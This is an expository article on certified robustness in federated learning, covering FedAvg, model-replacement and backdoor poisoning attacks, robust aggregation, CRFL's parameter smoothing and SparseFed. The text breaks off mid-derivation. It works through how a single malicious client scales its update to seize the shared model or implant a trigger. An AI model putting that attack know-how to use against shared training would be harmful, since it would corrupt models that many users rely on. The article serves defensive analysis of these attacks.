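# Certified robustness of federated learning against a bounded number of malicious clients

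## Federated learning, malicious clients and what a certificate promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them sharing their data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the change in the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages these changes and sends out the updated model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, where the text users type is useful for training a next-word predictor but sometimes includes passwords. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

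Federated learning keeps clients' data private, but this also prevents the server from checking what clients do. An attacker who controls a client can send any numbers to the server, and those numbers go into a model that everybody uses. Researchers working on certified robustness look for training methods with a proof that, as long as the attacker controls at most $m$ of the $n$ clients, a given prediction is the same as it would have been without the attacker.

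One client's influence depends on the setting. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100 of them, and most take part in every round of training. In cross-device federated learning, they are phones and other personal devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical cross-device population at a million to ten billion devices, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably take part once, if at all. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) notes that the most prominent systems in production are cross-device. An attacker who controls one hospital out of ten can therefore interfere in every round, while one who controls a single phone may get only one chance, though that can be enough.

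### One round of FedAvg, and how one client takes it over

FedAvg, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, repeats the same round $T$ times. The server picks some clients and sends them the current parameters $w$. Each client runs several steps of gradient descent on its own examples, ends up with slightly different parameters, and returns the difference, which is its update $u_i$. The server then adds the weighted average of the updates to the model:

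$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_i p_i u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the client's share of all the training examples that the participating clients hold. Take a model with a single parameter, currently $w = 2$, and four clients:

| Client | Examples | Weight $p_i$ | Update $u_i$ | Contribution $p_i u_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.04 |
| B | 200 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.02 |
| C | 300 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
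| D | 400 | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.12 |

The average update is +0.12, so the new parameter is 2.12. Client C's update goes in the opposite direction from the other three, but C may still be honest. Client data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs between clients. For example, no single user's phone holds a representative sample of the language. Honest updates therefore vary, and a defence cannot treat every client that differs from the majority as an attacker.

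Now suppose an attacker controls client A, the smallest of the four, and wants the parameter to be −3. The average update then has to be −5. The other clients contribute +0.08 between them, so A must contribute −5.08, and since its weight is 0.1 it sends −50.8. The model lands on −3 exactly. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case. For any average with fixed non-zero weights and any target $U$, client A makes the average equal $U$ by sending

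$$u_A = \frac{1}{p_A}\Big(U - \sum_{i \neq A} p_i u_i\Big)$$

In a network with millions of parameters the formula applies to each parameter separately, so the attacker chooses the whole model.

An attacker who cannot see the other updates does nearly as well. Late in training the honest updates are close to zero, so the attacker can train the model it wants, multiply that model's difference from the shared model by $1/p_A$ (here ten) and send −50. This moves the parameter to −2.92. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives this reasoning and adds that the attacker needs to know how much data the round's clients hold in total to get the factor right. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls the attack model replacement. In its experiments, one malicious client picked for one round made the shared model do what the attacker wanted on every input of the chosen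 kind.

### What attackers send, and what they want

Attacks on training are called poisoning, and they can use false data or false updates. In a false-data attack, the attacker alters a client's training examples, for instance by relabelling them, and then trains as normal. In a false-update attack, the attacker ignores the training procedure and sends any vector it chooses, as client A did. False updates are at least as powerful, because an attacker can always train on false data and send the result, whereas ordinary training on A's hundred examples is very unlikely to have produced the −50.8 that A sent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two attacks on a next-word predictor with 80,000 participants. To reach 50% accuracy on the attacker's task, the attack needed eight malicious clients when they sent scaled-up updates and 400 when they used only false data.

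Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor preserves general accuracy but makes the model assign the attacker's label to inputs that contain a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels that the attacker pastes into an image, or something already in the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, which doesn't require anyone to alter the image at prediction time. Backdoors are harder to notice than untargeted attacks because the model still passes an ordinary accuracy test.

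Malicious clients may also collude and change tactics between rounds, and they know the current model because the server sends it to them. The attacker need not break into anyone's phone. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert* that one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones, each of which counts towards $m$. The server often cannot inspect individual updates for oddities, because federated systems may run secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server. The attacker cannot control the server or the honest clients' training.

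### Why robust aggregation is not a certificate

The obvious fix is to replace the average with a rule whose result one extreme value cannot shift arbitrarily far. Researchers call this robust aggregation, or Byzantine-robust aggregation, after the distributed-computing term for machines that may behave arbitrarily. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the updates for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps only the update whose squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours have the smallest sum.

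These rules come with theorems, and the theorems concern parameters. For the trimmed mean, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If each client holds $s$ examples, the trained parameters end up within a distance of order

$$\frac{m/n}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

of the best possible ones, leaving aside logarithmic factors and the size of the model. The attackers account for the term on the left, and the other is ordinary sampling error. Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped losses, and for them Yin and colleagues show only that training passes through a point where the loss has little slope. Blanchard and colleagues prove something similar for Krum: the parameters reach a region where the loss is almost flat, provided that $2m + 2 < n$ and that the honest updates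 are independent draws from one distribution. Non-IID data break that last condition.

Recent work drops it and compares a rule's output with whatever the honest clients happened to send. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define a robustness coefficient as the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between the output and the honest average to the variance of the honest updates. They use it to give what they present as the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates, is robust. They also show that with $m$ malicious clients among $n$, no rule can have a coefficient below $m/(n-2m)$. With 10 malicious clients among 100, attackers can therefore sometimes force a squared error of about an eighth of the honest variance under any rule. That variance is larger when the clients' data differ more.

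Even a tight bound of this sort does not guarantee that every prediction stays the same. In the example with four clients, suppose the server takes the median of the updates, ignoring data sizes. Whatever client A sends, the median lies between −0.05 and +0.2, so the new parameter lies between 1.95 and 2.2. Suppose the model labels an input $x$ as spam when $wx > 2$. For $x = 3$ the product lies between 5.85 and 6.6, so client A cannot change the label. For $x = 1$ it lies between 1.95 and 2.2, so client A can.

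Anyone can make this check with one parameter, but with millions there is no comparably simple way to tell which small parameter changes alter which labels, and a backdoor needs to alter only a few. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accordingly describe robust rules as ensuring "*convergence* (but not integrity)". Avent and colleagues also report that several such rules did little in practice to stop the attacks in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019).

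### The certificate and certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof about one test input. Write $F(C, x)$ for the label that the finished system gives to input $x$ after training with the set of clients $C$, and let $C'$ be the same set after some of the clients have turned malicious. The certificate for $x$ at $m$ then reads, in the form that Cao and colleagues use:

$$F(C', x) = F(C, x) \quad \text{for every } C' \text{ with at most } m \text{ malicious clients}$$

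The certificate applies only to the input $x$; another input may have a stronger certificate or none. "Every $C'$" covers any choice of which clients to corrupt and anything those clients might send in any round, including unknown attacks. Some certificates cover a narrower class of attacks, and the stated bound should then include that restriction. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the clean model misclassifies $x$, the guaranteed label is wrong.

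A certificate for an image with a trigger on it means that poisoning by $m$ clients cannot change that image's predicted label. This helps only if the trigger does not already fool a model trained on clean data, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. If a method estimates its votes by random sampling, the certificate can also be wrong, with a probability that the defender fixes in advance.

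The largest $m$ for which the certificate holds at an input is that input's certified number of attackers; Cao and colleagues call it the certified security level. To judge a whole system they use certified accuracy at $m$, the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and certifies against at least $m$ malicious clients. Five test inputs are enough to see how it behaves:

| Test input | Correct label? | Certified number of attackers |
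|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 4 |
| 2 | yes | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 2 |
| 4 | no | 3 |
| 5 | yes | 0 |

Counting, for each $m$, the correct inputs whose certified number is at least $m$ gives the curve:

| $m$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that count | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Certified accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

At $m = 0$ the curve equals ordinary accuracy, at least when no sampling is involved, and it can only stay level or fall as $m$ increases. Input 4 never counts, however strong its certificate. No attack by $m$ clients can push accuracy on these inputs below the curve, and accuracy under any particular attack may be much higher. For backdoor attacks, Cao and colleagues compute the same quantity on test inputs that carry the trigger.

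### Two ideas from centralised learning

Randomized smoothing defends against a different threat, an attacker who alters the input at prediction time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, run it on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added, and return the most common label. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so no label's share of the votes can change much, whichever classifier is used. If the leading label is far enough ahead, the change cannot overturn the result, and the size of the lead gives a radius around the input within which the label is fixed.

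To defend against poisoning, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into disjoint parts, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote on every prediction. A hash function, which computes a number from the example, decides which part each example goes into. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote. Suppose eleven models vote 8 to 3 for a label. Two inserted examples can at worst make the vote 6 to 5, so the label stays the same, but a third could make it 5 to 6. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a related guarantee for bagging, in which each model trains on a random subsample of the data and the same example may appear in several subsamples.

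These voting certificates are stated in terms of the number of poisoned examples, which is the wrong measure for federated learning. Cao and colleagues object that a single malicious client can poison every example it holds. In the Reddit data they use, each user is a client and users have 247 posts on average, so one malicious user may already mean 247 poisoned examples. A false update, such as −50.8, does not correspond to any particular number of altered examples. The server also could not sort the examples into parts, because it never sees them.

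Researchers have found three ways around this. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a single model, clipping its parameters and adding noise to them in every round. It predicts by parameter smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the final model. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) and the later FLCert train an ensemble of $N$ models on groups of clients and let the models vote, so each malicious client can corrupt only the models whose groups include it. The third approach limits how far a few clients can shift a prediction by using user-level differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one client barely changes the distribution of trained models.

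## Bounding how far attackers can move one model: clipping and noise

CRFL changes only the server's part of federated training. Clients run FedAvg as before. The server trains one model, once, and applies every protective step after averaging the updates. It never needs access to an individual client's update, so CRFL also works under secure aggregation. A team that already runs FedAvg could add CRFL on the server and then calculate, for each test input, how strong a backdoor attack would have to be to change the predicted label. Xie and colleagues present CRFL as the first general framework for training federated models that are certifiably robust against backdoors.

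This approach applies randomized smoothing to the model's parameters instead of its input. Malicious clients can affect predictions only by moving the parameters, whatever they do to their data. The proof must therefore bound how far they can move the parameters and compare that distance with the noise the server adds.

### Training with noise, predicting by vote

Each training round runs as in FedAvg until the server has added the average update. The server then clips the new model. It computes the norm $\|w\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and if this exceeds a limit $\rho$ it scales all the parameters down until the norm equals $\rho$. Finally it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter:

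$$w \leftarrow \frac{w}{\max(1, \|w\|/\rho)} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The server sends the noisy model to the clients in the next round. After round $T$ the server clips once more and stores the result without noise.

CRFL clips the whole model, not the individual updates, so clipping alone does little to stop an attack. In the earlier example with four clients, client A sent −50.8 and moved the single parameter from 2 to −3. With $\rho = 2.5$, the server would clip the parameter to −2.5, which still has the wrong sign. Clipping matters to the proof because it limits how far apart two models can be.

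For parameter smoothing at prediction time, the server adds fresh noise to each of $M$ copies of the stored model and lets them vote, at the price of $M$ evaluations per prediction. The vote shares are estimates from a finite sample, so the server lowers the winner's share and raises the runner-up's by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2M}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the error probability it is willing to accept. With 1,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$ the correction is about 0.059, so observed shares of 76% and 4% count as 70% and 10%. If the winner is still ahead, the server turns the two corrected shares into a certified radius. Otherwise the input has no certificate.

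### The attack that the theorem covers

Xie and colleagues consider $m$ malicious clients who attack together in a single round $t_a$ and behave honestly in all other rounds. In round $t_a$, malicious client $i$ adds a trigger to a share $r_i$ of the examples in each training batch and changes their labels. It then trains as the protocol prescribes, for $\tau_i$ local steps at learning rate $\eta_i$. It multiplies the resulting update by a scale factor $\gamma_i$ before sending it, as in model replacement.

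The certificate treats all of these quantities and the client's averaging weight $p_i$ as fixed, and limits only the size of the trigger, measured as the norm $\|\delta\|$ of the change to a training example. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, switching one pixel from black to white is a change of norm 1, and switching four is a change of norm 2. The certified radius of a test input is the largest $\|\delta\|$ for which its label provably stays the same.

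This guarantee is narrower than one that covers anything $m$ clients might send. The server does not enforce the assumed scale factor, poisoning ratio or number of local steps, and the theorem does not cover an attacker who exceeds them.

### From one poisoned round to a radius

Suppose two training runs are identical until round $t_a$, when the malicious clients use clean batches in one run and poisoned batches in the other. Let $L$ be a constant such that changing a training example by $\delta$ changes its gradient by at most $L\|\delta\|$. Since only a share $r$ of each batch differs, after one local step with learning rate $\eta$, a malicious client's models in the two runs differ by at most $\eta r L \|\delta\|$.

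The copies already differ when the second step begins. If the loss is convex and the learning rate small enough, a gradient step on the same data never increases the distance between two models, so the gaps simply add up, and after $\tau$ steps the distance is at most $\tau \eta r L \|\delta\|$. The attacker multiplies this by $\gamma$, and the server's averaging multiplies it by $p$. Writing $a_i = p_i \gamma_i \tau_i \eta_i r_i$, the malicious clients together move the shared model by at most

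$$S = L \|\delta\| \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i$$

Next comes the noise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they coincide. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread $\sigma$ whose centres lie $S$ apart, it equals $S^2/2\sigma^2$. Xie and colleagues bound the divergence after the attack round by

$$D_{t_a} \le \frac{2 m L^2 \|\delta\|^2 \sum_i a_i^2}{\sigma^2}$$

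The factor $m$ comes from replacing the square of a sum with $m$ times the sum of the squares. The leading 2 could be ½ by the count above, and using the larger value halves the radius.

In every later round all the clients are honest, and the server clips and adds noise again. Clipping leaves both models inside a ball of radius $\rho$, so they are at most $2\rho$ apart when the noise arrives. Even at that distance the two noise clouds overlap a little. Where they overlap, the noisy model carries no information about which run it came from. The divergence therefore shrinks in each round, at least by the factor

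$$2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The noise added at prediction time supplies the last of these factors.

It remains to find how much divergence a vote can absorb. Call the corrected shares of the winner and the runner-up $v_A$ and $v_B$. The votes are computed from the noisy models, so the vote distributions in the two runs cannot differ by more than the models do. For the label to change, the runner-up has to draw level. The way to achieve this with the least divergence is to make both shares proportional to $\sqrt{v_A v_B}$ and scale the other labels' shares up to fill the gap. With shares of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for everything else, the result is 0.363, 0.363 and 0.274. In general the divergence needed is

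$$-\ln\!\big(1 - (\sqrt{v_A} - \sqrt{v_B})^2\big)$$

which comes to 0.316 in this case. As long as the attack causes less, the label stays the same. Setting the two sides equal and solving for the trigger size gives the certified radius:

$$\text{RAD} = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1 - (\sqrt{v_A} - \sqrt{v_B})^2\big)\, \sigma^2}{2 m L^2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} (p_i \gamma_i \tau_i \eta_i r_i)^2 \prod_{t=t_a+1}^{T} \big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\big)}}$$

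If all the attackers are alike, the sum is $m$ times a single term, so $m$ enters the denominator as $m^2$ and the radius falls as $1/m$. For a fixed trigger size $s$, the label is therefore certified against any number of attackers $m$ up to the one-attacker radius divided by $s$.

### What the radius comes to

The settings that Xie and colleagues list for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, make a fair example. Each attacker has a weight of 1/20 and a scale factor of 10, takes 30 local steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and poisons 5% of each batch. The clipping limit at the attack round is 3. For logistic regression, the model they use, they derive

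$$L = \sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$$

so $L^2 = 17$. With one attacker, noise of 0.01, vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1 and no help from later rounds, the calculation runs:

$$a = 0.05 \times 10 \times 30 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00075$$

$$\text{RAD} = \sqrt{\frac{0.316 \times 0.0001}{2 \times 17 \times 0.00075^2}} \approx 1.29$$

On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1, this prediction is safe from one attacker whose trigger switches one pixel from black to white, but not from one whose trigger switches two pixels, which is a change of norm 1.41. Against five identical attackers, the radius is 0.26.

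Modest changes in the settings greatly reduce the radius. If the attacker takes 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and poisons 10% of each batch, and the clipping limit is 15, then $a = 0.005$ and $L^2 = 257$. The same vote then gives a radius of about 0.05, a twentieth of the change that turns one pixel from black to white. Most of the reduction comes from the learning rate and the clipping limit. A learning rate of 0.01 is not unusual, and a larger model will generally have a larger norm.

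The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the shares after the sampling correction are 0.941 and 0.059, so no input can have a radius above 2.0 under the MNIST settings. With 100 copies the maximum is 1.15, which is lower than the radius for corrected shares of 0.7 and 0.1. Going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 raises the maximum only to 2.2.

### The later rounds do not help at realistic noise

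The product over later rounds in the theorem implies that an attack's effect fades as honest training continues, so the radius should grow with every clean round. How fast it grows depends only on $\rho/\sigma$, the ratio of the clipping limit to the noise. A small ratio requires a lot of noise, and because the server adds noise to every parameter separately, the length of the noise vector grows with the size of the model. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters (784 pixel weights and one offset for each of ten digits), so the noise vector's length is about $\sqrt{7850} \approx 89$ times $\sigma$.

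| $\rho/\sigma$ | Shrinkage factor per round | Clean rounds needed to halve the divergence | Length of the noise relative to a model of norm $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 2 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 15 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.9973 | 256 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.9999994 | 1.2 million | 18 |
| 300 | 1 to machine precision | – | 0.3 |
| 1,500 | 1 to machine precision | – | 0.06 |

The last two rows correspond to the worked examples above. At $\rho/\sigma = 1500$, the factor differs from 1 by less than $10^{-488{,}000}$, and it already rounds to 1 in double precision once the ratio passes about 8.3. At a ratio of 2, the shrinkage is large enough that 15 clean rounds raise the radius by about 40%. But the server would then add noise with 44 times the model's norm in every round, and there is little reason to expect the model to learn anything. No setting in the table gives useful shrinkage with noise smaller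 in norm than the model.

A small benefit of a factor of 1 is that the formula no longer depends on how many rounds have passed since the attack. The defender doesn't need to know when the attack happened and can simply use the largest clipping limit of any round that might have been attacked.

### The experiments

Xie and colleagues test CRFL on MNIST, on EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits, and on a table of loan records, which their code splits into 51 files. They use logistic regression for all three. They plot the certified rate and certified accuracy against the radius. The certified rate at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs whose certified radius is at least $r$. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ counts only those inputs that the model also classifies correctly. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*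 (2024), which presents a later defence of the same family, reports measures with the same names.

The script for the EMNIST certificates, *certify_emnist.py*, contains the exact settings. Most of its runs have one attacker with a scale factor of 10 who strikes in round 10 of 150. Since the script also contains the radius formula, it is possible to work out how much of each comparison the formula settles before any model has voted:

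| Quantity varied | Values | Effect on the radius if the vote shares stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.005 to 0.025 | 5 times larger |
| Malicious clients $m$ | 1 to 4 | 4 times smaller |
| Clients $n$ | 10 to 50 | 5 times larger |
| Poisoning ratio | 2.5% to 25% | 10 times smaller |
| Scale factor | 10 to 100 | 10 times smaller |
| Training rounds $T$ | 20 to 150 | none |
| Attack round, with $T = 45$ | 10 to 44 | none |

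The vote shares change, mainly with the noise. More noise increases the radius for any given vote, but it also makes the copies disagree more, so fewer inputs have a clear winning label and more get the wrong one. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), the noise that neutralised one newer attack cut the model's accuracy by nearly half.

Adding clients increases the radius because each attacker's weight falls. With equal weights, the radius grows in proportion to $n/m$ as long as the scale factor stays the same. An attacker doing full model replacement would raise the scale factor to match $n$, which would cancel the gain. According to a comment in the script, the local dataset size should also be checked when $n$ changes, because the script uses it to compute the number of local steps. If the experimenter divides a fixed dataset among more clients, each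 takes fewer steps and the radius grows faster than the table shows.

The last two rows matter because Xie and colleagues say their certificate accounts for the number of training iterations. In the script, the clipping limit starts at 4 and rises by 0.25 a round, while the training noise never exceeds 0.025. The ratio of limit to noise is therefore always at least 160 during training, and the shrinkage factor is 1. Any difference between the curves for 20 and 150 rounds, or for an early and a late attack, must come from the votes. Longer training may well make the model's votes more decisive, but this is a different mechanism from forgetting the attack.

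Xie and colleagues also combine CRFL with RFA, a robust aggregation rule based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. RFA computes this point as a weighted average in which distant updates get little weight. The script gives attackers weights of 0.0002 to 0.0003, whereas equal weights for 50 clients would be 0.02 each. Cutting the weight a hundredfold makes the radius a hundred times larger, and the script extends the radius axis to 400, compared with 4 for FedAvg. A change to a 28-by-28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a norm of at most 28, so a radius of 400 would cover every possible trigger.

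That result is weaker than it looks because the formula treats the weight $p_i$ as a constant. The weight is constant under FedAvg, but under RFA it depends on the update the attacker sends. A scaled-up update lies far from the rest and gets a weight of 0.0002, so with a scale factor of 10 its influence is 0.002. An attacker who skipped the scaling and stayed close to the honest updates could get a weight near 0.02, and so ten times the influence. A certificate for RFA would have to use the largest weight that any permitted attack can obtain, and the weights typed in for particular runs do not establish that maximum.

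The script's value of $L$ has a similar problem. $L$ depends on the norm of the model in the attack round, which the script sets to 4. According to a comment in the script, the real norm in round 10 is below 4, but the clipping limit the server enforces in that round is 6.5. Using that limit would cut the EMNIST radii by about a third.

Later attacks make the certified radii even smaller. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports an attack under which CRFL could not certify any test input beyond a radius of 0.0035.

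### Convexity, labels and the clean run

The attack-round bound requires a convex loss, because only then can the gaps from successive local steps simply add up. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but neural networks do not, so a gradient step can push two nearby networks further apart, and after 30 steps a small initial difference may have grown by an unknown amount. A different bound could allow for growth at every step, but it would increase exponentially with the number of steps. The experiments use only logistic regression, so they provide no evidence about certified radii for neural networks.

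The constant $L$ has a gap of its own. Xie and colleagues derive it by comparing two examples with different inputs and the same label, whereas a backdoor attacker changes the label as well. The gradient reacts to the new label even if the trigger is tiny. For logistic regression the missing term is easy to add. Changing a label moves the 1 in a vector of zeros to another position, which is a change of norm $\sqrt{2}$, and if the input has norm at most 1 the gradient changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ as a result. The full condition is then

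$$L\|\delta\| + \sqrt{2} \le L \times \text{RAD}$$

In the MNIST example, the right-hand side is 5.30. Relabelling uses 1.41 of that, which reduces the radius from 1.29 to 0.94, too small to cover a one-pixel trigger. In the example with a radius of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.79. Relabelling alone exceeds this, so the corrected certificate covers no relabelling backdoor, however faint the trigger.

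The same derivation assumes that inputs have norm at most 1. An MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a norm of about 9. Dividing pixel values by a suitable constant would satisfy the assumption, but it would also shrink the triggers, so the radius would be in the rescaled units. Without rescaling, $L$ would have to be several times larger and the radius correspondingly smaller.

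A user wants to know that the label is the one that attack-free training would have produced. In the proof by Xie and colleagues, however, the malicious clients multiply their updates by $\gamma$ in the clean run too, and only their data differ between the two runs. The comparison leaves out the effect of the scaling itself, which can be large. Under the MNIST settings, a gradient has norm at most $\sqrt{2}$, so 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 move a client's model by at most 0.042. Multiplying the update by 10 instead of 1, at a weight of 0.05, shifts the shared model by up to $0.05 \times 9 \times 0.042 \approx 0.019$. A vote of 0.7 to 0.1 with noise of 0.01 can tolerate a shift of only 0.008. Honest gradients are usually well below their maximum, especially late in training, so the real shift may fit within the margin, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

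### Which noise the votes include

A subtler problem is what the vote shares mean. In the appendix's divergence bound, the final model is random because of the training noise from the attack round onwards, plus the noise at prediction time. A label's vote share is therefore the probability that a new training run, with new noise in every round, followed by new prediction noise, yields that label. Estimating it would require retraining the model many times.

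The prediction algorithm instead takes the one model that the server trained and redraws only the final noise, so the share of votes it measures can differ from the share that the theorem requires. Suppose that half of all training runs end in a model whose noisy copies give label A 90% of the votes, and the other half in a model whose copies give it 30%. The theorem requires the average over all runs, which is 60%. A server that trained a model of the first kind measures 90% and computes too large a radius, and drawing more noisy copies doesn't correct the error.

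Other work on certified poisoning defences does use retraining. AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes smoothing over the training data, in which classifiers trained on differently randomised versions of the dataset vote. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) combines random subsampling of the data with noise on the inputs and flipped labels, and requires thousands of trained models for sound estimates. CRFL's main practical advantage is that it needs only one training run, so a repair that required thousands would remove most of the reason for using it.

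For convex losses, a simpler repair is to fix all the random draws of training, meaning the batches and the noise in every round, and compare the clean and attacked runs under the same draws. After the attack round, the two models are at most $S$ apart. Honest gradient steps on a convex loss, averaging and clipping do not increase this distance, and adding the same noise to both models leaves it unchanged. The stored models are therefore still at most $S$ apart. Only the noise at prediction time is left to hide the difference, and this is the noise that the algorithm samples.

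The resulting divergence is at most $S^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is now the prediction noise. If that noise is as large as the training noise, the published radius still holds, and it could be doubled because the conservative factor of 2 is unnecessary here. The product of shrinkage factors disappears, which does not weaken the bound at the noise levels in the experiments. The corrections for labels, input norms and scaling in the clean run still apply. The training noise does not contribute to this guarantee and only makes the model less accurate, so a server could add noise only when it predicts.

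The repair relies on convexity in every round after the attack, whereas the original argument needs it only in the attack round. With a neural network, honest training may amplify the attackers' shift in each remaining round, so the vote of one trained model does not prove what the clean run would have predicted.

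## Bounding the movement when attackers act in every round

CRFL's radius covers an attack in a single round, but an attacker who controls a hospital has no reason to stop after one round. If the attack continues, the changes it makes to the shared model add up, and honest training can also magnify the earlier ones. Honest clients compute each update from the current shared model, so a small change in round 1 alters the gradients in round 2, which alter the model for round 3, and so on until training ends.

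Suppose an attack in the first round makes two runs of a one-parameter model differ by 0.001, and nobody attacks again. If the loss is bowl-shaped, training pulls both runs towards the same minimum and the gap closes. If the runs lie on either side of a ridge, training moves them apart, and a gap that grows by 10% a round reaches about 14 after 100 more rounds. A neural network's loss can have both kinds of region. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) call this growth propagation error. They object that proofs for rules such as Krum bound the deviation in a single round but don't account for its later growth.

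### SparseFed's training rule

SparseFed limits how hard malicious clients can push and how many parameters any round can change. The server scales every update whose norm exceeds a limit $L$ down to norm $L$, and averages the results. It adds the average to a remainder stored from earlier rounds, changes the model only in the $s$ coordinates where this sum is largest in absolute value, and carries the rest forward. With three parameters and $s = 1$, two rounds might go like this:

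| Round | Average update | With the remainder added | Change to the model | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, −0.2, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.4, 0.2) | (0, −0.4, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.2) |

The defence assumes that attackers want to change different parameters from the honest majority, and that their share of the average is too small to reach the top $s$. It works only with clipping, because otherwise attackers can scale up their updates until their coordinates fill the top $s$. In one experiment, attackers who did this flipped every label they targeted. The remainder also helps attackers, because a change too small to reach the top $s$ in one round carries over to the next.

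CRFL needs only the averaged model, but SparseFed needs the norm of each client's update, which secure aggregation hides. Panda and colleagues sketch a cryptographic proof that a client could use to show that its update is within the limit.

### The two radius theorems

In the threat model, the attacker may add any vector to the average update in every round, as long as the vector's $\ell_1$ norm $|\cdot|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, is at most $b$. The theorems need no assumptions about triggers, local training or how the data differ between clients, so they cover far more attacks than CRFL's.

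The number of malicious clients affects the bound only through $b$. If 2 of the 100 clients in a round are malicious and $L = 5$, their combined push has an ordinary norm of at most 0.1. The limit on malicious clients has to hold in every round, but random selection sometimes picks more of them. If 2% of 10,000 devices are malicious and each round selects 100, about two rounds in 2,400 will contain eight or more malicious devices.

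A training procedure is coordinate-wise Lipschitz with constant $c$ if, for any two models $w$ and $w'$ and the same data, each coordinate of the honest update differs by at most $c\,|w - w'|_1$. The server multiplies the step in round $t$ by a learning rate $\lambda_t$, and the cumulative learning rate $\Lambda$ is the sum of these rates over all $T$ rounds.

Suppose the clean and attacked runs are a distance $D$ apart. Their honest updates then differ by at most $cD$ in each of the model's $d$ coordinates, or $dcD$ in total, and the attackers add $b$. After the step,

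$$D_{\text{new}} \le (1 + dc\lambda_t)\,D + \lambda_t b$$

From this recurrence Panda and colleagues derive a bound on the distance between the two final models:

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + dc)^{\Lambda}\, b$$

They call $R$ a certified radius. Here the term means a distance between parameters, whereas in CRFL it means the size of a trigger.

With sparsification, each run changes only $s$ coordinates per round, so the two steps can differ in at most $2s$ places, and $2s$ replaces $d$. In exchange, each run now applies a step that differs from its average update. The sparsity error $\gamma$ is a limit on the $\ell_1$ norm of that difference, and it counts once for each run:

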